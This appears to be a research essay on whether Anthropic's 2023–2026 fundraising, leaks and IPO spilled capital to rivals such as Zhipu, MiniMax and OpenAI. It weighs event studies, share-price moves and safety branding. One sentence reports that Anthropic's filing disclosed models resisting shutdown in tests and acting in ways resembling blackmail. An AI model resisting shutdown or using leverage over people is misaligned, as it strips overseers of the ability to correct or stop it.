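A rival's similarity to Anthropic can raise or lower its price, because industry news and lab-specific news both matter most to the companies most like Anthropic. *Does an Industry Effect Exist for Initial Public Offerings?* finds no significant average effect on rivals, apparently because the two influences offset each other. Rivals gained when an offering was the first in its industry after a quiet period, but lost when it was large and the industry was competitive, or when it was in the technology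 sector. An average effect close to zero for AI labs could also hide a mix of gains and losses.

Researchers can also compare leaks with planned announcements. Investors have usually priced in much of a planned announcement, but a leak can surprise them, so a real effect should be larger for a leak than for an announcement with similar content. The size of the surprise also depends on whose reaction researchers are studying. When Anthropic's pitch deck leaked in April 2023, it was news to the public but not to the investors Anthropic had already pitched.

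However, some leaks are deliberate. A lab or one of its backers may talk to reporters when markets are strong, hoping to bring in more money. The leak would then follow general enthusiasm, just as a well-timed funding round does. Researchers can check whether AI shares were already rising in the days before a leak, and give more weight to leaks the lab probably didn't want, such as the draft prospectus of September 2026, since Anthropic had little reason to publicise its losses early.

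Bad news is also useful because, if a successful round raises a rival's value, a failed or delayed one should lower it. *Competitive Effects of IPOs* cites evidence from other industries that rivals' shares usually fall around a large public offering but rise when the company withdraws it. Companies often withdraw offerings when markets are weak, so a rise in rivals' shares at such times is hard to attribute to general enthusiasm.

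### Tests that isolate one cause

A placebo test repeats the analysis where there should be no effect. Researchers could pick 1,000 random dates without funding news and run the same event study on each. About 50 should look significant at the 5% level by chance. If 150 do, the test is too lenient, and a significant result on the day of Anthropic's round is weaker evidence of an effect than it seems.

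A stricter version uses days when AI shares rose as much as they did on the day of the round, but no lab announced funding. If rivals did equally well on those days, their gains on the day of the round may have had little to do with Anthropic. Researchers can also look at companies that shouldn't react much. Eastmoney's *Anthropic冲刺万亿级IPO引共振 智谱涨近9%领跑市场* (2026) reported that MiniMax was up 4.9% on the morning after Anthropic published its S-1. Montage Technology, a chip company that sells no AI models, was up 4.6%, which suggests that much of MiniMax's rise was not specific to labs. The report linked the rally partly to a new benchmark product in the local market.

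Comparing Anthropic's funding rounds with OpenAI's could show whether investors respond differently to a safety-focused lab. If rivals gain equally from both labs' rounds, the safety focus probably adds little, though the fundraising itself may still matter. Peterson lists only five large rounds by the two labs between March 2025 and May 2026, two of them OpenAI's. The rounds also differ in size, price and timing, so researchers would struggle to attribute any gap in investors' response to the safety focus.

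SSI announced its plan for superintelligence in June 2024, three months before it reported raising any money, so a reaction to the announcement couldn't have come from a funding round. Investors may still have responded more to the founders' reputations than to their forecast. The effect of Anthropic's claim of a $40 trillion market is harder to isolate because the claim appeared in the same filing as the company's accounts.

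Companies can sometimes raise money without making new claims. When Anthropic priced its offering, it gave the underwriters 30 days to buy up to 147 million more shares, worth another $12.2 billion at $83 each, with no new forecast from Anthropic. But underwriters normally use such an option when the shares do well, so investors can anticipate the purchase. Instalments that investors agreed to months earlier have the same weakness.

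If investors respond to a safety-focused lab's claims, the lab could draw less capital to the rest of the industry by making more modest ones. If they respond to the amount it raises and its valuation, it would have to raise less or keep its terms private, and a listed company can't keep them private.

### What investors write and say

Share prices and funding totals show what investors did, but seldom why. In the working paper behind his 1993 article, Manski (1991) lists three sources of evidence on social influence: experiments, people's own explanations and their actual behaviour. Experiments and investors' own explanations could help show why they invested when data on funding rounds can't.

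The best document would be an investment memo, in which a fund's staff argue for a deal before the partners decide. Suppose the staff value a rival at $20 billion in one draft, then raise the figure to $26 billion two days later and give Anthropic's new round as the reason. That would be stronger evidence about the deal than any statistical study, but it wouldn't show whether a different investor would have invested at a $26 billion valuation anyway. Memos for rejected deals matter too, since a fund may have turned down a rival because it had just spent its money on Anthropic.

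Rivals' pitch decks can reveal which arguments they thought would persuade investors. If OpenAI used Anthropic's revenue or market estimate to support its own valuation, that would show that its fundraising drew on the signal, but not that investors were persuaded. Public announcements are even weaker evidence because, as Peterson points out, they can't establish what investors expected, especially when the lab published them after investors had agreed on the price.

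Court cases sometimes make private documents public. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, for example, led to the release of his 2015 email about its funding target. Such emails are more candid than press releases because people write them without expecting the public to read them. But each side in a lawsuit picks the documents that help its case, and few investors in AI labs have had to hand over theirs.

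Interviews can fill some of the gaps if the questions are specific. Researchers should ask investors what they offered before Anthropic's funding round, what they offered afterwards and what changed. Investors who are asked "Did Anthropic influence you?" may just say that they made up their own minds. Researchers should also interview people who declined to invest. They should do the interviews soon, because investors who made a fortune may remember their reasons as wiser than they were.

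An experiment could rule out general enthusiasm as an explanation. Researchers might give 200 professional investors the same description of a fictional lab and show a random half of them news of a competitor's huge funding round. Both halves would be equally enthusiastic about AI on average, so a clear difference in the prices they offered would come from the news. But the investors would be risking no money, and without colleagues or clients to impress, they might follow other investors less than they do at work.

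### What each method can show

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Event study against the broad market | Whether rivals' shares moved unusually when the news came out | Whether other AI news caused the move, or how much money rivals raised as a result |
| Event study against an AI index | Whether rivals gained more than other AI companies | Gains that the whole AI sector shared |
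| Difference-in-differences | Whether private rivals' funding changed more than that of similar companies | Whether the gap would have opened anyway, or any effect on both groups |
| Outside shocks | The effect of a lab raising more or less money, if the shock reaches rivals only through that lab | The effect of rounds that the shock didn't change |
| Comparing rivals by similarity | Whether the effect is strongest for companies like the lab | Learning and competition separately, if they cancel out |
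| Comparing leaks with planned news | Whether surprises move rivals more than expected news | The effect of the news alone, if someone timed the leak for a strong market |
| Placebo dates and companies | How often the method finds an effect where none should exist | What caused an effect that passes the test |
| Rounds by labs without a safety focus | Whether rivals react differently to safety-focused labs | Whether safety explains the difference, with so few rounds |
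| Claims without money, and money without claims | Which of the two investors respond to | How the two work together in an ordinary round |
| Memos, decks, court exhibits and interviews | The reasons that particular people gave | How common those reasons were, or what other investors would have paid |
| Experiments with investors | Whether news of a round changes the price they say they would pay | Whether they would do the same with real money |

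## What the funding events of 2023 to 2026 show

Since 2023, a few news events about safety-focused labs have been big enough that rivals' investors might have responded to them. There are too few for a statistical test, and nearly all coincided with other news, so no single event proves much. But they give some idea of how large the effect could have been.

### April 2023: the leaked deck

In April 2023, TechCrunch published parts of Anthropic's pitch deck, revealing how much Anthropic meant to spend and that it expected latecomers to be shut out. Several competitors raised money over the next six months. Three of the best-known rounds came in June and totaled about $1.7 billion. Inflection AI, which was building a personal chatbot, raised $1.3 billion. The Canadian lab Cohere raised $270 million, and the French lab Mistral raised €105 million (about $113 million) when it was weeks old.

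These investors had much bigger news to react to. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, reached an estimated 100 million users in about two months. In January 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest a reported $10 billion in OpenAI, roughly six times what the three rivals later raised. In late May, Nvidia forecast quarterly sales more than 50% above what analysts expected, and its shares rose 24% in a day. Microsoft and Nvidia, which both invested in Inflection, had ample reason to believe AI was valuable even without the leaked slide.

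Mistral's memo to investors also leaked that year. Like Anthropic, Mistral predicted an oligopoly, but it stressed that the leading companies were all American and that Europe needed one of its own. Investors could see that without reading Anthropic's forecast. The similarity between the two predictions is weak evidence that one lab influenced the other.

Investors also promised Anthropic more money in those months than they promised the three rivals combined. It raised $450 million in May, and in September Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion. If the leak did excite investors, Anthropic may have benefited most.

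### January 2026: two rivals go public

SSI and Anthropic raised money repeatedly in 2024 and 2025, but few listed companies depended enough on AI models for their share prices to show how investors in rivals reacted. That changed in January 2026, when the Chinese labs Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong a day apart.

Citic Securities valued MiniMax at about HK$53 billion (roughly $7 billion) using a multiple of its expected sales and comparisons with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic (Caixin, 2026). This is direct evidence that analysts used Anthropic's valuation to estimate a rival's.

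Investors largely ignored Citic's estimate. MiniMax's shares rose 109% on their first day, valuing the company at over HK$100 billion, nearly twice Citic's figure. The public had applied for more than 1,800 times the shares available to it, according to *两大AI“妖股”，杀回A 股* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 虎嗅网. The article attributes much of the later rise in MiniMax's and Zhipu's shares to scarcity, since each company had sold only a small stake. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-April, Zhipu's shares were more than 570% above their offer price. That was a month before the Anthropic news that commentators later credited for one of the stock's biggest jumps.

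### May 2026: reports of a $900 billion valuation

On May 13, Zhipu's shares rose 36.9% and MiniMax's rose 18.5%. GMT Eight's *Hong Kong AI Stocks Surge on Anthropic Fundraising and Benchmark Results* (2026) attributed the gains to reports that Anthropic was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation above $900 billion.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic in Talks to Raise $30 Billion at $900 Billion Value* (2026) appeared shortly after five in the morning in Hong Kong, a few hours before trading began and so early enough to have affected that day's prices. The Hang Seng Tech Index, which tracks large technology companies listed in Hong Kong, rose only 0.46% that day, according to RTHK's *Local stocks end on a flat note* (2026). Subtracting that rise leaves market-adjusted gains of 36.4 percentage points for Zhipu and 18.0 for MiniMax.

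This subtraction assumes that each share normally moves one for one with the index, because Zhipu's past returns are a poor guide to its expected return. The data firm PortfoliosLab calculated that Zhipu's shares had gained an average of 3.35% a day since listing. At that rate, the price would multiply almost 3,800 times in a year of 250 trading days.

A bigger problem for the Anthropic explanation is that Bloomberg's May 12 report contained little new information. Two weeks earlier, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Weighs Funding Offers at Over $900 Billion Valuation* (2026) had already reported that Anthropic was considering offers at that valuation. The May 12 report added the size of the round and that it might close by the end of the month, and a 37% jump is a lot to attribute to those details.

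Both companies also had good news of their own. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had just ranked Zhipu's GLM-5.1 first among open models, which anyone can download, in its comparison of coding agents. Dolphin Research's *New AI collaboration features ignite MiniMax; Xiaomi 17 Max big-screen flagship debuts* (2026) linked MiniMax's rise to a new product feature. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had listed paid subscriptions for its Doubao chatbot, which may have encouraged investors who doubted that Chinese users would pay for AI.

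MiniMax's 18-point gain is a rough upper limit on what the Anthropic news added to either share, assuming the news was equally good for both companies and no other news was holding MiniMax back. The other half of Zhipu's gain would then have come from something specific to Zhipu, most obviously the test result. MiniMax's feature presumably explains some of the 18 points, so an effect of 5 or 10 points from the Anthropic news is believable, as is no effect.

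Anthropic announced on May 28 that it had completed the round, raising $65 billion. This was the largest round in its history and more than twice the minimum that Bloomberg had reported. Zhipu's shares made no lasting gain in Hong Kong around the announcement. According to 虎嗅网, they rose as much as 23% on May 29, to HK$1,993, but collapsed within half an hour and closed down 1.4%. Caixin dates the same peak to Thursday, May 28, which would put it before the announcement, because the Hong Kong market had already closed by then.

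MiniMax signed an agreement that Friday to prepare for a second listing, in mainland China, and Zhipu had been working on its own mainland listing since February. Both companies were seeking more capital before Anthropic finished its round.

### June 2026: Anthropic's models go offline

In June, Anthropic's rival Zhipu benefited when the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled access to both. On June 15, the first day of trading in Hong Kong after the order, Zhipu's shares closed more than 32% higher, while the Hang Seng Tech Index rose 1.28%, according to Securities Times. Zhipu beat the index by about 31 percentage points.

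Kumar (2026), in *Zhipu stock surges 33% as Anthropic curbs open door for China AI*, argues that the order created an opening for Chinese labs because customers had seen how quickly they could lose access to American models. Zhipu encouraged this view when it launched its GLM-5.2 model, saying that advanced AI should not "be withdrawn at any time".

MiniMax is a good test of this explanation because it earns more than 70% of its revenue outside China, so it had at least as much to gain as Zhipu from foreign customers looking for a substitute. But when Zhipu was up 37% during trading, MiniMax was up only 2%, according to 钛媒体's *大模型港股走强，智谱一度涨超40%*. Investors seem to have been buying Zhipu in particular, probably because of the new model. *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source* (Chang, 2026) ties the jump to that release and notes that Zhipu charged about a tenth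 as much as Anthropic for its premium plans. Bank of America had also begun recommending both Chinese companies.

Zhipu's shares rose on good news for Anthropic in May and on bad news for Anthropic in June. The two rises are consistent, because a huge funding round suggests that AI models in general are valuable, while a ban on one lab's models sends its customers to other labs. But if commentators can link a rival's gains to Anthropic whether the news is good or bad, the link is hard to disprove.

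News about Zhipu itself is a more consistent explanation. Its shares also rose by over a quarter during trading on May 22, when MiniMax's rose nearly 17%. Investing.com's *China AI majors Zhipu, Minimax surge* (2026) attributed the gains to a report that both companies might join Hang Seng indexes, which would oblige some funds to buy their shares. Yicai Global's *China’s Zhipu AI Hits Record High After Launching API* attributed Zhipu's rise to a faster service for its business customers. Zhipu had a new product or test result to show investors on May 13, May 22 and June 15, but there was news about Anthropic's fundraising only on May 13.

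### July 2026: from share prices to capital

Zhipu's market value passed HK$1 trillion on June 22, although its 2025 sales were only about $105 million. The economist Pan Helin, speaking to the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily (2026), attributed the rise to a shortage of available shares, an expectation that buyers from mainland China would arrive soon, and enthusiasm for AI. In *Z.ai's HK$1tn rally tests China AI boom*, Li (2026) asked whether investors were responding to a real advance in technology or joining a frenzy over scarce shares.

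Within weeks, Zhipu used its higher valuation to seek more capital. It sought to raise HK$31.4 billion (about $4 billion) by selling new shares, according to Cao (2026), in *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements*. Raising that much would have required selling only 2.9% of the company at its June 22 value, compared with 38% at the HK$51 billion that one broker had estimated in January. MiniMax sought another HK$16 billion (about $2 billion) from new shares and convertible bonds, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. It planned to spend the money on computing and developing models, according to Hsiao (2026), in *MiniMax bets US$2 billion on AI infrastructure*. So the third link in the critics' chain, from a higher valuation to more capital for a rival, clearly holds.

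Anthropic's news appears to have added little to what MiniMax and Zhipu raised, even on generous assumptions. Suppose all of MiniMax's 18-point gain on May 13 came from the Anthropic report, Zhipu got the same boost, and the boost lasted until July. Without the report, both companies' share prices would have been about 15% lower, and selling the same number of shares would have raised about $0.9 billion less than the actual $6 billion. Anthropic's own round that May was 70 times as large as that difference.

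The July sales also came as early investors were becoming free to sell, and Hsiao describes MiniMax's shares as already sliding. By November 6, according to etnet's *Stock Quote* (2026), Zhipu's shares had fallen to HK$426.20, 82% below their June 22 close and well below their April price. Any lift Zhipu got from Anthropic in the spring did not last, even though Anthropic's valuation rose by more than half between its May round and its November listing.

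### November 2026: Anthropic's listing

Anthropic went public in a bad month for technology shares. On November 5 the Nasdaq had its largest one-day fall in 19 months, after Democratic gains in the US midterm elections raised fears of tighter AI regulation. A week later Nvidia's chief executive resigned. *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says potential investors had been pressing Anthropic for a lower price. Its expected valuation had fallen even though its run-rate revenue had reached about $81 billion by the end of October, according to Nolan's *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* (2026).

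Anthropic's Nasdaq IPO raised $81.3 billion, not counting the underwriters' extra shares, beating SpaceX's June record of $75 billion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026).

The first day of trading, November 19, was harder to interpret. Anthropic closed 17% above its offer price but 13% below the price of the first trade. 吕 cites an analysis of 21 large US listings since 2008 in which Anthropic had the weakest first half hour of trading. The Nasdaq fell 2.25% the same day, and the Dow, which contains far fewer technology companies, fell 2.19%. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that worries about the outlook for AI had pushed the main US indexes to seven-month lows.

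Hong Kong investors could first respond on November 20. MiniMax fell 10.8% and Zhipu 7.2%. The Hang Seng Tech Index fell 3.78%, so the market-adjusted falls were 7.0 and 3.4 percentage points. Both companies had joined that index since May, so their own losses pulled it down a little and made the adjusted figures slightly too small.

Shares in Anthropic's smaller competitors fell when it came to market, which looks like capital diversion. But small investors can't have moved much money. By 吕's figures, they traded a record $772 million of Anthropic shares that day but bought only about $60 million more than they sold, roughly half the figure for SpaceX's first day. Institutions paid for most of the $81.3 billion offering and may well have sold other AI shares to do so. However, they had known the size of the offering for days, so they would have had good reason to start selling before November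 20.

Hong Kong stocks also fell for other reasons. The Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026) mentions disappointing results from the internet company Tencent and fears that tighter US limits on chip exports would hold back Chinese AI. Some companies that don't compete with Anthropic for customers lost value too. An index of Hong Kong biotechnology companies fell more than 5%, and the games company NetEase fell more than 17%.

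### Big moves on ordinary days

The falls of November 20 look less unusual when compared with the rest of the year. On November 17, two days before Anthropic started trading, MiniMax fell more than 7% and Zhipu more than 5%, according to *恒生科技指数跌超1%，AI大模型“双雄”下挫，芯片股走强* (陈, 2026). Adjusted for the market, these falls were about the same size as those after the listing.

Both shares had also swung widely in calmer months. 第一财经's *港股收盘丨恒指跌0.37% 智谱跌逾13%* has Zhipu down more than 13% on June 9, when the Hang Seng Index fell 0.37%. In August, Zhipu gained over 14% in one day, as 第一财经's *港股收盘丨恒指涨0.54% 智谱涨超14%* (2026) reported, and lost over 13% on August 18, according to 东方财富网's *港股收盘｜恒指涨0.07% 智谱跌逾13%* (2026). Its 10% rise on August 21, on reports that Anthropic's listing might break records, therefore recovered only part of what it had lost three days earlier.

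| Date in 2026 | Main news | Zhipu | MiniMax | Hang Seng Tech | Zhipu, adjusted | MiniMax, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 13 | Anthropic reported to seek $30 billion; test result for GLM-5.1 | +36.9% | +18.5% | +0.5% | +36.4 | +18.0 |
| June 9 | – | −13% | −8% | +0.3% | −13 | −8 |
| June 15 | Anthropic's models offline; GLM-5.2 released | +32% | – | +1.3% | +31 | – |
| August 7 | – | +14% | +10% | +0.8% | +13 | +9 |
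| August 18 | – | −13% | – | −0.9% | −12 | – |
| November 13 | Nvidia's chief executive resigns | −10% | −8% | −3.0% | −7 | −5 |
| November 17 | – | −5% | −7% | −1.1% | −4 | −6 |
| November 20 | First Hong Kong session after Anthropic's listing | −7.2% | −10.8% | −3.8% | −3.4 | −7.0 |

*Adjusted figures are percentage points after subtracting the Hang Seng Tech Index. Whole numbers are approximate. A dash means that the market reports gave no specific news or no closing figure.*

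These dates aren't a random sample, because the press is more likely to report large moves. They show that such moves happen without any news about Anthropic, but not how often. November 20 doesn't stand out, but May 13 and June 15 still do, and each coincided with news about Zhipu's own models.

### OpenAI's round at a lower price

OpenAI matters more to the critics' claim than Zhipu or MiniMax because it is Anthropic's closest rival and raises far more money. In early November it raised about $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, less than it had first sought. On December 2 it was still about $9 billion short of its target.

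OpenAI agreed to the lower price before Anthropic's shares began trading, so Anthropic's listing can't have caused it. Anthropic's S-1 is a more likely cause because it came out on October 26, just before OpenAI settled. But investors were already cooling on the whole sector by then, and Anthropic had to lower its own hopes in the same weeks, which suggests a common cause.

OpenAI's fundraising may have been slow since then partly because some money went to Anthropic instead. Seven technology companies agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic shares at the offer price, almost three times what OpenAI was still looking for. Two of them, Microsoft and Nvidia, already own part of OpenAI and might otherwise have bought more of it. There is no public evidence that either turned OpenAI down to buy Anthropic's shares, and each could probably afford to invest in both.

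OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in the week of the listing that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply, according to Stan. This is hard to reconcile with a round that was still nearly half unfilled two weeks later. Investors may want AI shares that they can sell at any time, which OpenAI can't offer until it goes public, as it plans to do in 2027.

Even the reduced price was 47% above OpenAI's March valuation. Over roughly the same period, OpenAI's reported annualized revenue rose at least 52%, from between $25 billion and $33 billion to $50 billion. Investors were paying slightly less for each dollar of revenue than before, so revenue growth could explain the higher price without any boost from Anthropic.

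### How much of the rise these events could explain

The two labs' announced rounds show most clearly how funding has grown. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic raises $65B in Series H funding* lists most of these rounds, and the November share sales make up the rest.

| | 2025 | 2026, to early December | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's rounds and listing | $16.5 billion | $212.6 billion | 13 times |
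| OpenAI's rounds | $40 billion | $133 billion | 3.3 times |
| Both labs | $56.5 billion | $345.6 billion | 6 times |
| Anthropic's revenue | $4.6 billion | $33.2 billion in nine months | 7 times |

*Anthropic's 2026 total leaves out the $1.9 billion that went to existing shareholders. The table omits separate investments by cloud companies.*

The two labs' combined funding grew about as fast as Anthropic's revenue. Since September 2025, Anthropic's valuation has grown more slowly than its revenue. These figures fit fairly well with the simple explanation that customers bought more AI and investors followed them.

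Zhipu's models also improved. In June, GLM-5.2 came within about one percentage point of Claude Opus 4.8 on a test of long programming tasks, and in August its successor matched Claude Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's general index, according to Securities Times. Earlier in the year, Zhipu had raised the price of access to its models by 83%, and usage still grew by 400%, according to 虎嗅网. An investor could have backed Zhipu on those facts alone.

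OpenAI also raised $122 billion of its $133 billion by the end of March, before the May reports, the $65 billion round and the listing, so these events can't explain most of its funding. Even if OpenAI would have raised nothing in November without them, which is implausible, they would account for $11 billion of the $93 billion increase in its funding between 2025 and 2026, or 12%. The generous estimate for Zhipu and MiniMax was similar, at 15% of what they sought in July.

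The main gap in this calculation is that it omits Anthropic's $30 billion round in February, which came shortly before OpenAI's largest round. If Anthropic's round led to a tenth of the $122 billion OpenAI raised, the share of OpenAI's increase due to Anthropic's fundraising would roughly double, to about a quarter. But the two labs were negotiating with investors at the same time, so OpenAI's backers had probably mostly decided before Anthropic announced anything.

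These events could therefore plausibly explain about a quarter at most. The true figure is probably a few percent and could even be negative, since Anthropic's share of the money the two labs raised rose from 29% in 2025 to 62% in 2026. These estimates cover only the effects of particular announcements. Investors' confidence in frontier AI also grew gradually over three years. Anthropic's success must have contributed to that growth, but its contribution can't be measured from daily share prices and the dates of funding rounds.

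## How much depends on the lab being safety-focused

Anthropic's rounds and listing could explain at most about a quarter of the growth in OpenAI's funding between 2025 and 2026. Any other lab that grew as fast might have had the same effect. The safety focus contributes to this effect only if investors react differently to a lab that warns of danger, or if the lab wouldn't exist without its safety mission.

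### Danger as advertising

A warning that AI could cause a catastrophe is also a claim that AI will be very powerful. An investor can ignore the danger and invest because of the claimed power. If a model could help design a weapon, it could probably help design a drug too. Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, suspects that Anthropic chooses its warnings partly for this reason. By his account, it warns the public about AI replacing workers and has given investors a list of jobs it could automate. He admits he isn't very confident about the motive.

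In November 2026 the nonprofit Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, an open letter whose signatories say that Anthropic "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public".

Such branding may also make a lab's forecasts more believable. Every lab has a motive to exaggerate how useful its models will be, but a lab that calls them dangerous seems to be speaking against its own interest. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that Anthropic told investors its views might bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". By Spence's logic, a warning is credible if a lab that didn't mean it would be unwilling to take those risks.

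Suppose an investor thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will take over most office work, and then a cautious lab forecasts that it will. If the lab would make that forecast 90% of the time when it is true and 45% of the time when it is false, the investor's estimate should rise to 33%. If the investor instead thinks the lab gains from sounding important and would make the forecast 80% of the time even when it is false, the estimate should rise only to 22%.

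Investors have some reason to suspect such a gain. Strict rules can keep out smaller competitors, and the investor David Sacks, an ally of President Trump, has long accused Anthropic of using fear for political advantage, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity.”* (2026).

Even a believable warning can lower the price of AI shares, because it makes a ban or a disaster look more likely. Suppose a rival will be worth $500 billion if the forecast comes true and nothing if it doesn't. If the forecast raises the investor's estimate of that chance from 20% to 33%, the rival's value to the investor rises from $100 billion to $167 billion. That gain disappears if the warning also persuades the investor that governments are 40% likely to shut the rival down. For the more suspicious investor, a 9% chance of a shutdown is enough to cancel the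 gain.

### Signs that danger puts investors off

If emphasizing AI's dangers helped sell shares, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to do so in its S-1. Mowshowitz thinks the company instead tried to "sound as much as possible like a normal company" while claiming a grand mission. In the filing's best-known sentence, Anthropic attributes the fear of existential risk to unnamed people inside and outside the company, and limits it to AI without proper safeguards.

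However, there is evidence that Anthropic has not hidden the dangers of AI. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, compares the length of the risk sections in several technology companies' filings. Anthropic's was the longest at 69,800 words, followed by Quantinuum's at 50,400, while Meta's was 15,600. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had tried to resist shutdown in tests and had behaved in ways resembling blackmail.

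The length of the risk section in Anthropic's IPO filing is weaker evidence than it seems, since long risk sections protect companies from lawsuits. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) argues that the company covered the risks to its shareholders at length and the risks to everyone else hardly at all. Anthropic seems to have disclosed a lot of danger in the least alarming way it could. One would expect more alarming language from a company that thought danger attracted buyers, though its lawyers would probably have insisted on cautious wording anyway.

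In February 2026, the month it raised $30 billion, Anthropic loosened one of its best-known safety promises. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for developing dangerous models. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute called this "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business". She thinks the company is dropping a "veneer of safety" that no longer serves its interests.

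Khlaaf and the signatories of the open letter both criticize Anthropic but disagree about the effect of its safety label. If she is right, the label had become a burden with investors or customers by early 2026. They could both be right about different periods. A small lab that needs idealistic staff and donors gains more from a safety label than a large one seeking money from pension funds.

The public offering was only a weak test of how much investors value the safety label. The open letter appeared on November 18, the day Anthropic priced its shares above its proposed range, according to Ma (2026) in *Anthropic’s record $81.3 billion IPO triggers public doubts over safety*. If investors had been paying much extra for safety, we would expect an attack on the label by Nobel laureates to hurt the offering, but orders were mostly in by then, and only about 430 people had signed by the following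 evening, according to Frank (2026) in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*. The sceptical analysts Ma quotes doubt that Anthropic can make money while customers can use free models, and they don't mention safety.

No published survey seems to have asked AI investors whether warnings about AI's risks make them more or less willing to invest. Many may not know how to price those risks, as Bloomberg suggested in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026).

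Investors who saw danger as a sign of power could also have heard warnings about AI from sources other than safety-focused labs. In a 2022 survey cited by Fortune (2026), the typical machine-learning researcher put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe. The chief executives of OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined Anthropic's in signing a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

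### The sell-off of September 14

The largest price reaction to a safety-focused lab's statement was a drop in share prices. On Saturday, September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI capabilities to advance more slowly, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him. On Monday, shares in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, fell 10% and those of the memory-chip maker SK hynix fell more than 6%, according to 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026). Nvidia closed down 3.3%.

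The wider market fell much less than Nvidia. The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026) reports that a Nasdaq index fund fell 0.5%, while CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq fell 1%. Nvidia's fall was therefore 2.3 to 2.8 percentage points larger than the market's.

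Investors seem to have reacted to the proposed slowdown rather than to the danger. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, reports that Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose on the day of Amodei's call. All three spend heavily on chips and could save money if the race slowed. The starkest warnings had also come the week before, when an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the labs of gambling with people's lives. Another, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Share prices between those warnings and Amodei's call would be a better test of how investors react to warnings of danger alone.

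Even so, SoftBank's fall suggests that a safety-focused lab can make investors less keen on its rivals. The effect on OpenAI's fundraising is less clear, since a month later OpenAI was still seeking a much higher valuation than it had in March.

### What would have happened without Anthropic

The estimate of a quarter compares what OpenAI raised with what it would have raised if Anthropic's rounds hadn't happened. If Anthropic had never existed, other labs would have won some of its customers and used that revenue to attract investors.

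Suppose other labs would have sent 80% of the same signal. Anthropic then answers for the remaining 20% of any spillover. A quarter of the growth in OpenAI's funding is about $23 billion, so Anthropic's part would be:

(1 − 0.8) × 23 = $4.6 billion

| Share of the signal other labs would have sent | Spillover Anthropic answers for | As a share of the growth in OpenAI's funding |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $11.5 billion | 12% |
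| 80% | $4.6 billion | 5% |
| 95% | $1.2 billion | 1% |

The right percentage depends on the signal. It is probably close to 100% for forecasts, since any lab can predict an enormous market and several have. It should be lower for revenue. Without Anthropic, businesses would have bought AI from OpenAI or Google, but perhaps less of it or later, because Anthropic led in coding tools. A public offering by another frontier lab would also have come later, since OpenAI plans to list in 2027.

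If other labs would have sent an equally strong signal six months later, Anthropic didn't add to the total spillover, but it did bring the money forward by six months. In a race between labs, that timing could matter as much as the amount of money.

**Where the founders would have gone.** Amodei had co-led the OpenAI team behind the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, and several of his co-founders had worked on the same research. If they had stayed, OpenAI would have been stronger and might have sent most of Anthropic's signal itself. If they had moved to universities, more of the signal would have been lost. Neither seems very likely, because they had fallen out with OpenAI's leadership and thought time was running out to start a competitor. The most plausible alternative is that they would have founded a similar startup with different investors, in which case close to 100% of the signal would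 still have been sent.

Removing a lab also changes how much the others spend. In Tullock's model, going from four equal labs to three cuts total spending by 11%, but each remaining lab spends 19% more because it has a better chance of winning. So Anthropic's existence could speed up the industry as a whole while reducing what each rival spends.

If Anthropic would have existed anyway and its safety focus only made its forecasts more convincing, the focus accounts for just a fraction of the $4.6 billion, such as a quarter, or a little over $1 billion. But if the founders couldn't have recruited their early staff without a safety mission, the focus accounts for all $4.6 billion. The safety label may therefore matter more for its effect on researchers in 2021 than for its effect on investors now.

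### The critics' case

Ellen argues that Amodei and his colleagues sped up AI twice, first by scaling up language models at OpenAI and then by founding a competitor. He says he is presenting a one-sided case. His history supports the first claim better than the second. By his account, GPT-3 interested researchers at Google and Meta in 2020, but their executives held back until ChatGPT became a hit more than two years later. If so, a popular product prompted the investment, rather than another lab's belief in AI.

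Anthropic had trained its first Claude model by the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, but kept it for research. A less cautious lab might have released the model and set off the AI boom earlier.

Mikhail Samin, who runs the AI Governance and Safety Institute, focuses on broken promises. He says Amodei gave at least two early backers the impression that Anthropic wouldn't advance the frontier of AI capabilities. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it described as doing so. Some employees have said that holding back was an early strategy and never an explicit commitment. Samin also cites a leaked memo in which Amodei conceded that the prospect of future funding gives investors "soft power" over the company.

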